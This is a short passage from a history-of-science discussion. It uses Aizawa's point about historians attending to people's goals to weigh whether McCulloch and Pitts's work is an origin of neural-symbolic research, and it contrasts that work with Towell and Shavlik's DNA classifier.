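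Aizawa also argues in the comments that historians should pay attention to people's goals in using a concept. This advice partly supports the origin claim and partly weakens it. If McCulloch and Pitts were mainly concerned with logic and neurons, their subject was closer to neural-symbolic research than the emphasis on Turing machines suggests. But their goal was to show that a brain can have ideas, whereas Towell and Shavlik wanted a classifier that made fewer mistakes about DNA.
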